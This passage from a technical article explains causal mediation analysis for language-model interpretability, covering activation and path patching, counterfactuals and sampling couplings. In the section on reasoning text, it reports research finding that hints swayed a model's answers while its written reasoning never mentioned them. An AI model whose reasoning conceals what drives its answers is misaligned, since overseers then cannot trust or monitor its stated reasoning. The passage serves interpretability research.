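Suppose the two aspirin populations were sets of prompts, with "recovery" as the model's output. Run 3 would output 1 for every prompt in population 1 and 0 for every prompt in population 2, so we could tell the populations apart by patching a single prompt.

This works because, for a fixed prompt pair, *M(a')* and *Y(a, m)* are constants. A constant is statistically independent of everything, so cross-world independence holds trivially. *M(a')* also takes a single value with probability one, so the sum in the mediation formula reduces to one term, the output of run 3. This applies to outputs the model computes before any random sampling, such as logits.

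As well as a deterministic model, the analyst needs the ability to overwrite activations. If she could only read them, she could run every prompt and never see the France prompt together with the head's Italy vector. She would therefore have no data on the average outcome given that combination, just as there was no data on people who took the drug without aspirin. Determinism does not settle whether an overwritten activation is a fair stand-in for one that the model produces by itself.

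Across prompts, cross-world independence generally fails. The words that the two prompts of a pair have in common help to determine the mediator's baseline value, and they also help to determine how strongly the output responds to the mediator. To see what this does to the mediation formula, give the toy network a second input, *w*, which stands for those common words and stays fixed when *x* changes:

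*m = 2x + w* and *y = x + 3m + wxm*.

Half of the prompt pairs have *w* = 1 and half have *w* = −1.

| *w* | *M(0)* | *Y(1, m)* | *Y(1, M(0))* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 + 4*m* | 5 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 + 2*m* | −1 |

The patched runs give 5 and −1, which average 2. The mediation formula, applied to the pooled prompts, first averages the response over all pairs to get *E[Y(1, m)]* = 1 + 3*m*, then averages that over the baseline mediator values 1 and −1 to get 1. The average baseline output is 0, so the pure direct effect is 2, and the formula gives only half of that. The formula is wrong here because the pairs with the higher baseline mediator are also the pairs whose output depends on it more.

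An analyst who knew about *w* could apply the formula separately at each value and get the right answer. But in a real model, *w* is the whole sentence frame, and grouping prompts by frame and country pair leaves one pair in each group. Applying the formula to one pair is the same as repeating run 3. Averaging the patched runs needs no independence assumption, because each run computes the right value for its own pair.

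### An identification proof for a vision-language model

Some researchers still carry the assumption over from epidemiology to neural networks. In *CausalPrune*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study models that answer questions about images. Such a model turns an image into hundreds or thousands of visual tokens and processes them with the words of the question. Their method saves computation by deleting the visual tokens that matter least. The treatment is a token's actual vector, the baseline is a mask in its place, and the mediator is a hidden state in a later layer. In an appendix, they assume that *Y(v, m)* is independent of *M(v')* given the text of the question, where *v* and *v'* are values of the visual token, and derive the mediation formula from this.

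Zheng and colleagues justify the assumption by arguing that the text blocks every confounding path and that the noise terms are independent. But the text of a question does not fix the image. Someone can ask "What color is the car?" about many different photographs, and in each one the other visual tokens influence both the hidden state and the answer, as *w* does in the toy network. Conditioning on the image as well makes the assumption true, but it is then true of any deterministic model, so the proof is unnecessary.

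The appendix also claims that, under cross-world independence, the natural direct and indirect effects, which it defines as the pure direct and pure indirect effects, sum to the total effect. The first toy network is a counterexample. Everything in it is constant, so the independence holds, but the two effects are 1 and 6 and the total effect is 9.

The pruning method does not depend on any of this. Zheng and colleagues run the model forward and backward once on the actual image and question, then score each visual token by multiplying its vector, entry by entry, by the gradient of the loss (the rate at which the loss changes as the vector changes). They subtract a correction based on 128 calibration samples, add a second gradient score for each pruning layer, and keep the tokens with the highest scores. No step averages over values of the mediator. They describe the layer scores as first-order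 approximations of the mediation formula, but a gradient at one input approximates effects at that input, where cross-world independence holds automatically, so any error comes from the approximation.

The correction is meant to remove confounding between visual tokens and text, but a gradient with respect to one token already holds all the others fixed. The correction may help for some other reason. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, the average benchmark score was 63.2 with the full method, 62.5 without the correction and 63.0 without the mediation step. These scores measure how well the pruned model answers questions, so they are not evidence for or against the identification proof.

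### The first study of a language model

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought the method to language models with a study of gender bias. In their worked example, the model was given the prompt "The nurse said that" and assigned a probability of 22.4% to "she" and 3.1% to "he". The outcome is the probability of the anti-stereotypical pronoun divided by that of the stereotypical one, here about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised it to 13.1. They measured every effect as a relative change from the baseline, so the total effect for this sentence was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

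For the direct effect, they ran the "man" prompt with the mediator at its "nurse" value, and for the indirect effect, they ran the "nurse" prompt with the mediator at its "man" value. These are the pure direct and pure indirect effects, each divided by the baseline outcome. They noted that the statistical literature on identification did not apply to them because, given a trained model, a researcher can observe the outcome for the same sentence under any intervention.

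To study neurons, they put 169 professions into 17 sentence templates, which made 2,873 prompts, and patched neurons at the position of the profession. To simplify the processing, they used only single-token professions. To study attention heads, they took sentences from Winobias and Winogender, two existing collections in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and the possible continuations are "was caring" and "was screaming". Here the intervention changed "she" to "he". The mediator was the head's attention weights, which control how much each earlier word contributes to the head's output, not the output vector itself.

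On the profession prompts, the average total effect was 112 in GPT-2 small and 225 in GPT-2 XL, the largest version. It was 0.12 in a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights, so training must have produced nearly all of the effect. The indirect effects were concentrated in a small share of the heads and neurons. On Winobias, patching 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had as large an effect as patching all of them, and the first six of those ten were in layers 4 and 5. Patching about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of patching all of them. The effects were also concentrated in a few heads in Transformer-XL and XLNet, two other models that predict the next word. Results for BERT and its relatives, which fill in missing words, depended on how the researchers scored the continuations.

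The other 134 heads may still affect the output. Many heads reduced the effect, so ten heads can match the effect of the whole set if the effects of the rest cancel out. The effect computed for each sentence is exact, but the average depends heavily on which sentences are included. For the main Winobias results, Vig and colleagues dropped sentences with a negative total effect and the lowest quarter of those with a positive one, which left 87 of 160 for GPT-2 small. The average total effect was 0.249 with this filter and 0.115 without it. On the profession prompts, the average was 129 for stereotypically female professions and 15 for stereotypically male ones.

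### Averages over sampled prompts

A patched run gives the exact effect for one prompt pair, apart from rounding error. Researchers usually want to draw conclusions about a whole class of prompts but test only a sample of it, so the average effect they measure has sampling error.

A common test case is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Vaidvanathan and colleagues patched corrupted values into all 144 heads of GPT-2 small at once, on 1,000 prompt pairs. The logit difference between the two names fell by 3.68 on average, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 0.15. This implies a standard deviation of about 2.4 between pairs, or two thirds of the average. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many pairs.

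The usual formula for such an interval assumes that the pairs are independent draws from the class of interest, but prompts made from templates often are not. The 2,873 profession prompts come from 17 templates, so if the claim is about sentences in general, the effective sample size is closer to 17 than to 2,873.

Researchers also usually look at their results after a few hundred runs before deciding whether to continue, or score every head and report the best. Both habits make ordinary confidence intervals miss the true value more often than their stated error rate. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) offers intervals that account for both.

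The first step is to state what the average is over: a distribution of inputs, a distribution of interventions and a score between 0 and 1. For activation patching, the score is the share of the clean behaviour that the patch restores,

*(Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a')) / (Y(a) − Y(a'))*,

which is the pure indirect effect divided by the total effect. Asiaee sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. If the number of pairs *n* is fixed beforehand, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality says that the sample average is within *ε* of the true average, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, when

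*n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)*.

A margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence requires 738 pairs. Dividing *δ* by 144 gives 95% confidence that the intervals for all 144 heads are correct together, but raises the requirement to 1,732 pairs.

A confidence sequence gives an interval after every run, and with probability at least 95% all of these intervals contain the true average. The researcher can therefore stop whenever she likes, even when the result looks best. Asiaee builds one version from Hoeffding's inequality and a tighter one from a betting argument. Suppose a gambler starts with one dollar and bets, at fair odds, that the true average is not 0.90. If it is 0.90, the chance that he ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 5%. The interval after each run contains every candidate value against which the gambler has not yet reached 20 dollars. When the scores vary little, his money grows quickly when he bets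 against wrong values, so the interval shrinks quickly.

Betting intervals can need far fewer samples than Hoeffding intervals. Asiaee restored sets of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, and each set recovered between 95.9% and 97.2% of the clean behaviour on average. After 2,000 samples, the Hoeffding intervals extended about 0.07 to either side of the estimate and the betting intervals about 0.005. Establishing that the 13-head set recovers at least 90% took 1,875 samples with Hoeffding intervals and 102 with betting intervals. The seven-head set had a lower estimate than the three-head set, 0.959 against 0.964, but even their betting intervals overlap. A better way to compare two sets is to run both on the same prompts and build an interval for the difference, which usually varies less.

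In simulations with 500 repetitions per setting, the Hoeffding intervals contained the true value every time, and the betting intervals contained it in 93% to 100% of repetitions across settings. Asiaee reports that coverage always met the nominal level, although 93% would fall short of the 95% used in the paper's other experiments.

The method guarantees an estimate of the declared average, and changing the declaration can change the answer substantially. Asiaee compared a handwritten-digit classifier with a reduced version that kept 256 of its 512 hidden units, swapping some of the retained units' values between images. The two networks agreed 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. Cutting the scores off at 0 and 1 can also change the average. If a patch restores 140% of the behaviour on one prompt and 20% on another,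 the average is 80% without the cutoff and 60% with it. With the cutoff, a head that consistently works against the clean answer scores 0, the same as a head that does nothing. Asiaee states that the intervals address estimation and leave open whether an explanation captures the model's causal structure.

### Cost and gradient approximations

Runs 1 and 2 can store every component's activation at once, but each component then needs its own patched run. Noising the heads of GPT-2 small one by one takes 146 runs per prompt pair, or 146,000 for 1,000 pairs. There are far more neurons than heads, and Vig and colleagues added neurons to their selection in groups of 96 because smaller steps would have taken too much computation.

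Attribution patching replaces the patched runs with a gradient. The gradient of *Y* with respect to an activation gives the rate at which the output changes when the activation moves slightly, and one backward pass through the model computes it for all components. The estimated effect is

*(M(a) − M(a')) · ∇Y*,

with the gradient taken in run 1 to approximate noising and in run 2 to approximate denoising. Two forward passes and one backward pass give a score for every component in one direction, however many there are.

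In the first toy network, these estimates are exact. The gradient of *y* with respect to *m* is 3 + *x*, which is 4 in run 1 and 3 in run 2. Multiplying by the change in *m*, which is 2, gives 8 and 6. The interaction between *x* and *m* causes no error because *y* is linear in *m* for any fixed *x*. Errors arise when the output is nonlinear in the mediator.

Suppose instead that the output is 0 when *m* is below 1 and *m* − 1 otherwise. Many networks contain such units. Moving *m* from 0 to 2 changes the output by 1. At *m* = 0 the gradient is 0, so the denoising estimate is 0 and the component looks irrelevant. At *m* = 2 the gradient is 1, so the noising estimate is 2, twice the true effect.

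Attention can produce the same error. A head turns scores into attention weights with the softmax function, which is almost flat when one word has nearly all the weight. The gradient with respect to the scores is then close to zero, even if the other prompt would move all the weight to another word. One remedy is to recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the steps after them. Another is integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at several points between the two activations. In the example with the bend, the gradient is 0 for half the way and 1 for the other half, so the average is 0.5 and the estimate is exactly 1. Each point requires an additional forward and backward pass.

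According to Zheng and colleagues, the error of their gradient score is at most half the model's maximum curvature times the squared length of the token's vector, plus smaller terms. To first order, masking a token changes the output by the *sum* of the products of gradient and vector entries, so positive and negative products can cancel. Their score is the square root of the sum of the *squared* products. Squaring prevents this cancellation, and the bound does not account for the resulting error. In a linear model with just two products, 3 and −3, masking the token changes nothing and the bound is zero, but the score is about 4.2.

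Gradients can save computation by scoring every component so that only the highest-scoring ones are patched. Patching corrects overestimates, but a component whose gradient is zero is never patched, so its effect can be missed. The adaptive version of Asiaee's method reduces this risk. It can draw some of its tests from gradient scores, such as those of AtP*, a successor to attribution patching, and it draws the rest from the declared distribution of interventions. It then weights each result by the test's probability under the declared distribution divided by its probability under the mixture, so the average still estimates the original quantity. The mixture requires more samples when there is little to find. In the digit experiment, where the tests favoured units with large outgoing weights, certifying the reduced network at 90% took 131 samples with the mixture and 64 without it.

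## Is a patched run a true counterfactual?

Researchers often report a patched run as a fact about what would have happened, for example, that the model would have favoured "Paris" less strongly if this head had produced its Italy vector. Some specialists in causal inference object that a patch is only an intervention, and that statements about what would have happened need stronger evidence. Their objection relies on the distinction between the three levels of causal question in Judea Pearl's ladder.

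### Pearl's three levels

Association is about what an observer sees without interfering. Intervention is about what happens when someone sets a variable. A counterfactual is about what would have happened to a particular unit under a different setting, given what actually happened to it.

Xia, Pan and Bareinboim (2022), in *Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation*, use an invented casino to distinguish the levels. It has three slot machines, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and each day one pays out 60% of the time, one 40% and one 20%. A data scientist suspects that the casino predicts from each customer's mood which machine she will choose, and always sets that machine to 40%. The next machine in the cycle 0, 1, 2, 0 would get 60%, and the remaining one 20%.

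Under this model, customers who choose machine 0 win 40% of the time. If the staff send customers to machine 0 at random, a third of them have a 40% chance of winning there, a third 60% and a third 20%, so they also win 40% of the time overall. But a customer who chose machine 2 would have had a 60% chance at machine 0. A casino that shuffled its payouts without predicting anyone's choice would produce the same 40% in both cases, but its machine-2 customers would have had only a 40% chance at machine 0. Data on association and intervention therefore can't distinguish the two casinos, even though their counterfactuals differ.

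Anyone who knows the casino's rules can work out the 60% with a three-step recipe from Pearl:

1. Abduction: use what happened to infer the hidden facts. She chose machine 2, so her mood pointed to machine 2 and the best payout was on machine 0.
2. Action: change her choice to machine 0 and leave her mood and the payouts alone.
3. Prediction: compute the result, a 60% chance of winning.

### The Eiffel Tower example

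*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, February 2026) applies the ladder to research on the internals of language models. In its example, a model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and outputs "Paris". The counterfactual question is what the model would have output if its layer 5 activation had taken the value it takes for "The Colosseum is in".

They argue that abduction would have to infer which hidden factors, beyond the recorded activations, explain this particular run, and that prediction would then have to hold those factors fixed. In their view, activation patching carries out only the action step because it lacks the structural model that the other two steps need. They conclude that most counterfactual claims in the field are interventional claims "narrated counterfactually".

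If a patched run gives only interventional evidence, it can't give the pure or total indirect effect for a prompt pair, because those effects are defined by nested counterfactuals, which are at the highest level of the ladder of causation. This would be a serious problem for the calculations in the previous section.

### When nothing is hidden

Abduction is necessary because investigators usually don't know the hidden factors. Correa, Lee and Bareinboim (2021) note in *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments* that we can't obtain a fully specified model for most real systems.

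A neural network is an exception because nothing is left to infer in the abduction step once the prompt and weights are known. Joshi and colleagues write each layer's activation as a function of the previous layer's, starting from the prompt, with no noise term. The patched run then carries out the action step by overwriting the activation, and the prediction step by computing the later layers with the same weights.

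The interventional question is what the model outputs when we run it on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and set the activation to its Colosseum value. The counterfactual question is what it would have output on the original run if the activation had taken that value. We answer both by evaluating the same function at the same arguments, so for a single run they have the same answer. The casino's 40% and 60% differ only because the interventional figure averages over moods and the counterfactual one doesn't. If we intervene only on customers whose mood points to machine 2, sending them to machine 0 also gives 60%.

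If "the layer 5 activation" means the whole residual stream at every position, the Eiffel Tower question can be answered without an experiment. Every later layer receives exactly what it receives in the Colosseum run, so the output must be the same as in that run. A patch to one head or one token position leaves other information about the Eiffel Tower in place, so finding its effect requires running the patched model.

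This reply follows from the definitions and is not a published rebuttal of Joshi and colleagues, though Vig and colleagues gave a similar reason in 2020 for setting identification results aside. Joshi and colleagues do not rule this reply out. Their list of open questions includes when patching coincides with a counterfactual in transformers, and their coding guide places a patching result for one specific prompt at the counterfactual level. For outputs that a deterministic network computes before sampling, patching and the counterfactual coincide whenever the counterfactual is about the activation itself.

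### What remains of the objection

The equivalence covers one run, but most published claims are broader. A patch on the Eiffel Tower prompt gives no information about other landmarks, phrasings or models, as Joshi and colleagues also point out. Averaging over many prompts gives evidence about the set of prompts the researcher sampled from, but a mechanism that works on those may fail on others.

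The equivalence also applies to a vector, not to the concept a researcher associates with it. Suppose she patches in the Colosseum vector and concludes that the model would have said "Rome" if it had represented a different *location*. The vector may also carry information about the building's age or the country's language. In a simplified causal model with a "location" variable, this other information is again a hidden factor, so the patched run doesn't show what would have happened if location alone had changed.

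Whether patching can establish that a component is necessary depends partly on the definition of necessity. Joshi and colleagues call a component necessary for an input if ablating it would have changed the output. One run with the component ablated tests this for that input and that replacement value, although they treat it as a counterfactual claim that patching evidence can't establish. The run can't establish that the model has no other way to produce the behaviour. If two heads each supply the same name and either is enough, ablating one changes nothing, but ablating both removes the behaviour. It is harder still to establish that a circuit is unique, because many different circuits can pass the same patching test.

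### An audit of 186 claims

Joshi and colleagues coded 186 claims from 50 papers published between 2021 and 2026 to find out how often papers claim more than their methods support. They gave each claim one level for its method and one for its wording. They counted linear probing, which trains a classifier to predict a property from activations, as association, and usually counted patching and ablation as intervention. They classed wording such as "correlates with" as associational, "mediates" as interventional, and "encodes", "computes" or "the circuit" as counterfactual.

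Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 53.5% were worded above the level of their method (95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%). The gap was one level for 76 claims and two levels for 23. Most of the claims with a one-level gap used counterfactual wording for an interventional method. The rate was almost the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere in the papers (52.9%), so limited space in abstracts doesn't explain the gap.

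Joshi and colleagues call this a pilot study, and its result depends heavily on how they coded the wording. They didn't use a formal scheme to sample the papers. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the original coding, and people checked 43 of the claims against the papers and found that 84% needed no correction. When seven language models, including the original one, independently coded all the claims, their agreement on the size of the gap was 0.56 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A hedge such as "may encode" did not lower a claim's level. Recoding 12 claims whose gap came only from conventional phrasing reduced the rate to 47.0%. Joshi and colleagues say the figures measure how readers could misunderstand the wording and are not evidence that the findings are wrong.

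Another problem is that their top level mixes different kinds of claim. "This is the only circuit" is a claim about all possible circuits, and "layer 5 encodes location" is a claim about meaning. Neither is a counterfactual in Pearl's sense, which concerns one unit under another setting. The audit therefore supports the complaint that papers overstate generality, meaning and uniqueness, but it doesn't show that patched runs aren't counterfactuals.

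### Counterfactuals that an experimenter can sample

Experiments can test some counterfactuals even in systems that nobody can re-run. At the casino, the staff could ask each customer which machine she is about to play and then send her to a random one. If the data scientist is right, 60% of those who intended to play machine 2 but were sent to machine 0 would win. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl described this kind of experiment in 2015.

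Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, call a distribution realizable if some sequence of physical actions can draw samples from it in every system that fits the causal graph. Their central assumption is that a unit can undergo each causal mechanism at most once. For example, an antidote can't be relied on to return a patient to her original state, because she may have developed a tolerance to the drug.

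Within that limit, they show that an experimenter can sometimes sample a nested counterfactual directly. In their example, an AI system issues speeding tickets from traffic footage, and auditors suspect that it penalises certain car colours. Colour may also affect the driver's speed, because pedestrians and other drivers react to it. The auditors film a blue car and edit the pixels to make it red, so the footage shows a red car travelling at the speed it had when it was blue. The system's decision on this footage is *Y(red, M(blue))*, where the mediator *M* is speed. This works even if unrecorded obstacles on the road affect both the speed and the ticket, when ordinary randomised trials can't identify the direct effect. The method requires colour to reach the ticketing system only through pixels that the auditors can edit.

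The method fails when a sample would need two versions of one variable. Suppose *X* affects *A*, and *A* affects both *Z* and *Y*. To observe *Y* under one value of *X* and *Z* under another, the experimenter needs the same unit's *A* under both values of *X*. The job seeker's confidence posed this problem in the workshop trial. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) also describes the obstacle as needing a second version of a variable.

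Such distributions also cannot be calculated exactly from the data that experiments on people can provide, unless the researcher assumes something about the form of the equations. *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026) proves this for every counterfactual outside the realizable class.

Re-running a network removes the assumption behind both results. A researcher can run a prompt with *X* at one value, store *A*, and run the same prompt again with *X* at the other value. If she draws prompts at random and runs each under every setting she needs, she can sample any joint distribution of activations and logits across those settings. Raghavan and Bareinboim do not discuss this case, but the conclusion follows from allowing a unit to undergo a mechanism twice.

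Where a causal path leaves the network, the part outside can be observed only once. Auditors of an automated ticketing system can run it on as many edited videos as they like, but they can't observe how fast the same driver would have gone in a different car. Likewise, someone studying a chatbot can compute its reply to an altered message but not what the user would have written next.

### When the model samples its words

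So far the outcome has been a logit or a probability. A deployed model usually draws each token at random from its probabilities, and the draw adds a hidden factor. Suppose a patch changes the probabilities of three tokens as follows:

| Token | Clean run | Patched run |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 |

The probability that the sampled token would have been different under the patch depends on how the random draws in the two runs relate to each other. A coupling is a rule that draws both tokens together while leaving each run's own probabilities unchanged.

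- **Inverse-CDF sampling.** The sampler lines the tokens up in the order A, B, C, gives each a stretch of the interval from 0 to 1 as long as its probability, and picks the token where a random number lands. A number below 0.5 gives A in the clean run and B in the patched run. A number above 0.5 gives B and then C. With a shared random number, the token always changes.
- **Independent draws.** The token stays the same only if both runs draw B, which happens a quarter of the time. It changes with probability 3/4.
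- **Shared Gumbel noise.** The sampler adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each token's logit and picks the highest total. Tokens A and B compete in the clean run, and B and C in the patched run, each time with equal logits. B wins both contests only if its noise is the highest of the three, which has probability 1/3. The token changes with probability 2/3.
- **Maximal coupling.** This rule keeps the token the same as often as the probabilities allow. B has probability 0.5 in both runs, so the token can stay the same half the time, and it changes with probability 1/2.

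All four rules produce the same clean and patched frequencies, so data from separate runs cannot distinguish between them. The aspirin example has the same problem. The clean and patched probabilities only narrow the answer to between 1/2 and 1, and two of the rules reach those limits. The answer from inverse-CDF sampling also depends on the order of the tokens, and changes from 1 to 1/2 if the order is B, A, C.

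If the software is otherwise deterministic, running it with the patch and the same random seed shows which token that program would have printed. This is a true counterfactual about the model and its sampler together, but not about the model's weights alone, because another sampler with the same probabilities could give a different answer. Averaging over many seeds doesn't remove this dependence, since the average converges on 1 for one sampler and on 2/3 for another.

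Fixing the seed also doesn't determine how to match up the random numbers once the texts differ. If the patched run inserts one extra word near the beginning, every later random number is used to pick a different word of the sentence.

Researchers can avoid choosing a coupling by measuring probabilities. The patch lowers the probability of A by 0.5 and raises that of C by 0.5 under every coupling. Its effect on any average outcome that depends on one run at a time is also the same under every coupling. Researchers need a coupling only to estimate how often an individual output would have changed.

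### Rewriting a text with the same noise

Some researchers want to know how a particular sentence would have read if the model had been different. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, point out that token probabilities don't determine this without a specified sampling mechanism. They choose Gumbel noise. Given the noise, the text is a deterministic function of the model, so they can follow Pearl's recipe by inferring the noise, changing the model and generating again with the same noise.

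Abduction here requires sampling the noise, because many noise values could have produced the observed sentence. At each position, the method first draws the observed token's total score (logit plus noise), which must be the highest. It then draws a lower total for every other token. Subtracting the logits gives one set of noise values consistent with the sentence, and the altered model generates its text with those values. Researchers who generate the original text themselves can save the noise and skip this step.

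Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to look for side effects of editing a model. In one test, they changed GPT2-XL's weights to make it place the Louvre in Rome, then took 500 continuations of unrelated Wikipedia openings, each at most 25 tokens long, and regenerated them with the edited model. An ideal edit would have left these almost unchanged. For this edit and a similar one that moved koalas to New Zealand, the regenerated texts differed from the originals by an edit distance of about 10–15%, the smallest change among the techniques they compared. In 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris, the regenerated version mentioned Rome 54.6% of the time and still mentioned Paris in the rest. Other details changed too. A sentence saying that Bernard le Gendre founded the museum in 1308 became one saying that Pope Hadrian founded it in 1108.

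The edit changed the probabilities, but the edit distance also depends on the coupling. A sampler that preserved tokens more often would make the same edit look more precise. Ravfogel and colleagues defend Gumbel noise as simple and well established in research on human choice, but they accept that other mechanisms are possible.

Chatzi and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024), give another reason to reuse the original run's Gumbel noise. Reusing it ensures counterfactual stability, which means a different token can replace the original one only if its probability has grown by a larger factor than the original's. Suppose a model draws A when A has probability 0.6 and B has 0.4, and a change then raises A's probability to 0.7. With the same noise, the model still draws A, whereas an independent draw would switch to B 30% of the time.

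Stability is a reasonable requirement, but it doesn't always determine a single answer. All four rules satisfy it in the three-token example. A's probability falls to zero, so any token may replace it, while only C can replace B, because C's probability rises from zero. Gumbel noise also favours the original text. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) observes that conditioning on a token always raises its probability in the counterfactual text. In the example, B has probability 0.5 in an ordinary patched run but 2/3 if the clean run drew B. This preference can be useful. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), which generates altered versions of student writing, uses the recovered noise as an adjustable control on how closely the new text resembles the original.

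### Reasoning text as a mediator

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can be a mediator just as an activation can. For example, *a* can be a question with a hint and *a'* the same question without it. A researcher can take the reasoning the model wrote for *a*, place it after *a'*, and record the probability of the hinted answer. The increase over an ordinary run on *a'* is the pure indirect effect through the text.

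Unlike an activation, the reasoning varies between runs on the same prompt, so *M(a)* is a distribution of texts. The average effect is still exact in principle, because the random numbers that produce the reasoning are independent of those that produce the answer, and cross-world independence therefore holds by construction for a fixed prompt pair. The researcher can sample many texts under one prompt, insert each after the other prompt and average the results. This doesn't require a coupling between draws under the two prompts, because the average doesn't depend on which text would have replaced which. Determining whether one particular answer would have been different without the hint does require a coupling, because the result depends on how the draws are paired.

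In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan, Macar and colleagues used repeated sampling to find which sentences in a model's chain of reasoning affect its final answer. They generated 100 continuations from a given point and compared the answers that followed the original sentence with those that followed when the model wrote a sentence with a different meaning. The sentences with the largest effects typically set out a plan or went back on an earlier step.

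*Thought Branches*, a 2025 follow-up by Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, applied mediation analysis to hints that influenced an answer although the reasoning never mentioned them. The influence built up gradually over the text and persisted after the researchers removed the hint from the prompt. So a hint can act through the reasoning even when no single sentence reveals it. Editing the reasoning by hand had small and unstable effects compared with choosing among sentences that the model had sampled itself. Deleting a sentence can also be misleading, because the model may write the same thing again a few lines later, so the researchers resampled repeatedly until the content stopped reappearing.

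### When identical runs differ

The reply from determinism depends on a model giving the same logits each time it processes the same input. On real hardware this can fail even without random sampling. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. In ordinary double precision, (1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 1. A server that processes several users' requests together may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests arrive at once.

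In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 that always chose the most probable token. They received 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When they rewrote the model's operations so that the number of simultaneous requests no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 responses were identical.

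The differences can be larger in long chains of reasoning, where one changed token affects everything after it. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Yuan, Li and colleagues reported that a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy varied by up to 9%, and its response length by up to 9,000 tokens, with the type and number of processors and the batch size. The model again always chose the most probable token, and used bfloat16, a 16-bit number format.

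Most patching studies run a model on the researcher's own machine, where she can fix the batch size and use 32-bit numbers, so numerical errors are usually far smaller than the effects she reports. The errors can matter in bfloat16, where numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. A patch that appears to shift a logit of 20 by about 0.1 may only have changed the rounding. Researchers can check for this by patching an activation with its own stored value from the same prompt. By composition, *Y(a, M(a))* equals *Y(a)*, so any difference between the patched and unpatched runs is numerical error, and a patching effect of similar size is not evidence that the component did anything.

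## How does path patching isolate one route?

Activation patching measures a component's total effect on the output, so it can't distinguish between the routes that produce that effect. Suppose patching a head in layer 5 lowers the logit difference by 2. The head may have raised the logit of the right answer directly, or it may have supplied information that a head in layer 9 needed to find the answer.

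Path patching changes what a component sends along chosen connections only. In a small example, a sender *H* feeds a receiver *R*, and the output *y* depends on both:

*R = 2H* and *y = H + R + HR*.

*H* is 0 under the baseline prompt and 1 under the treatment prompt. Since *R* and *y* each receive *H* separately, there are four combinations of the values they can receive.

| *H* as read by *R* | *H* as read by *y* | *R* | *y* |
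|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Patching *H* everywhere raises *y* from 0 to 5. Patching only the direct connection from *H* to *y* raises it by 1, and patching only the route through *R* raises it by 2. The single-route effects add up to 3, and the remaining 2 is the product *HR*. Neither single-route patch includes this product because it is zero unless both routes carry the treatment value.

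### Path-specific effects and the recanting witness

The middle two rows of the table show what statisticians call path-specific effects. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) defines them with a modified causal model. The analyst selects some of the connections in the graph. Every variable keeps its equation, but its inputs along unselected connections are fixed at the values they would have under the baseline. The path-specific effect is the change in the outcome when the treatment replaces the baseline in this modified model. The pure direct and pure indirect effects are special cases.

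Their motivating example is AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS that can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics, and patients take painkillers for the headaches. In the model, everything except the headaches affects survival directly. To find out whether antibiotics and AZT interact badly, a researcher might ask how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. The pneumonia must then have two values, the one it would have with AZT for its direct effect on survival and the one it would have without AZT for its effect on antibiotic use.

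The pneumonia is therefore a recanting witness, like the job seeker's confidence in the workshop trial. Avin and colleagues use the name because such a variable is treated as changed on one route and unchanged on another, like a witness who changes their story. A variable other than the treatment is a recanting witness if a selected route runs from the treatment through it to the outcome and a blocked route also runs from it to the outcome. In the small example, the prompt is the treatment and *H* is the recanting witness. If *H* were the treatment, the effect through *R* would be a pure indirect effect with no recanting witness.

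When there is a recanting witness, even a complete set of ideal experiments does not identify the effect. Avin and colleagues prove this with two models of a yes-or-no witness, each with three equally common types of people:

| Type | Model 1: witness without treatment, with treatment | Model 2: witness without treatment, with treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

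In both models, two thirds of people have the value 1 without treatment and one third have it with treatment, so no experiment can distinguish the models. Suppose the witness reaches the outcome by two routes, and the outcome is 1 if either route carries a 1 or a fair coin lands heads. For the path-specific effect, we send the treated value along one route and the untreated value along the other. In model 1, everyone has a 1 either with or without treatment, so the outcome is always 1. In model 2, people of type 3 have a 0 in both cases, and the coin lands tails for half of them, so the outcome is 1 with probability 5/6. Both models satisfy Pearl's assumption of independent errors, so that assumption cannot distinguish them either.

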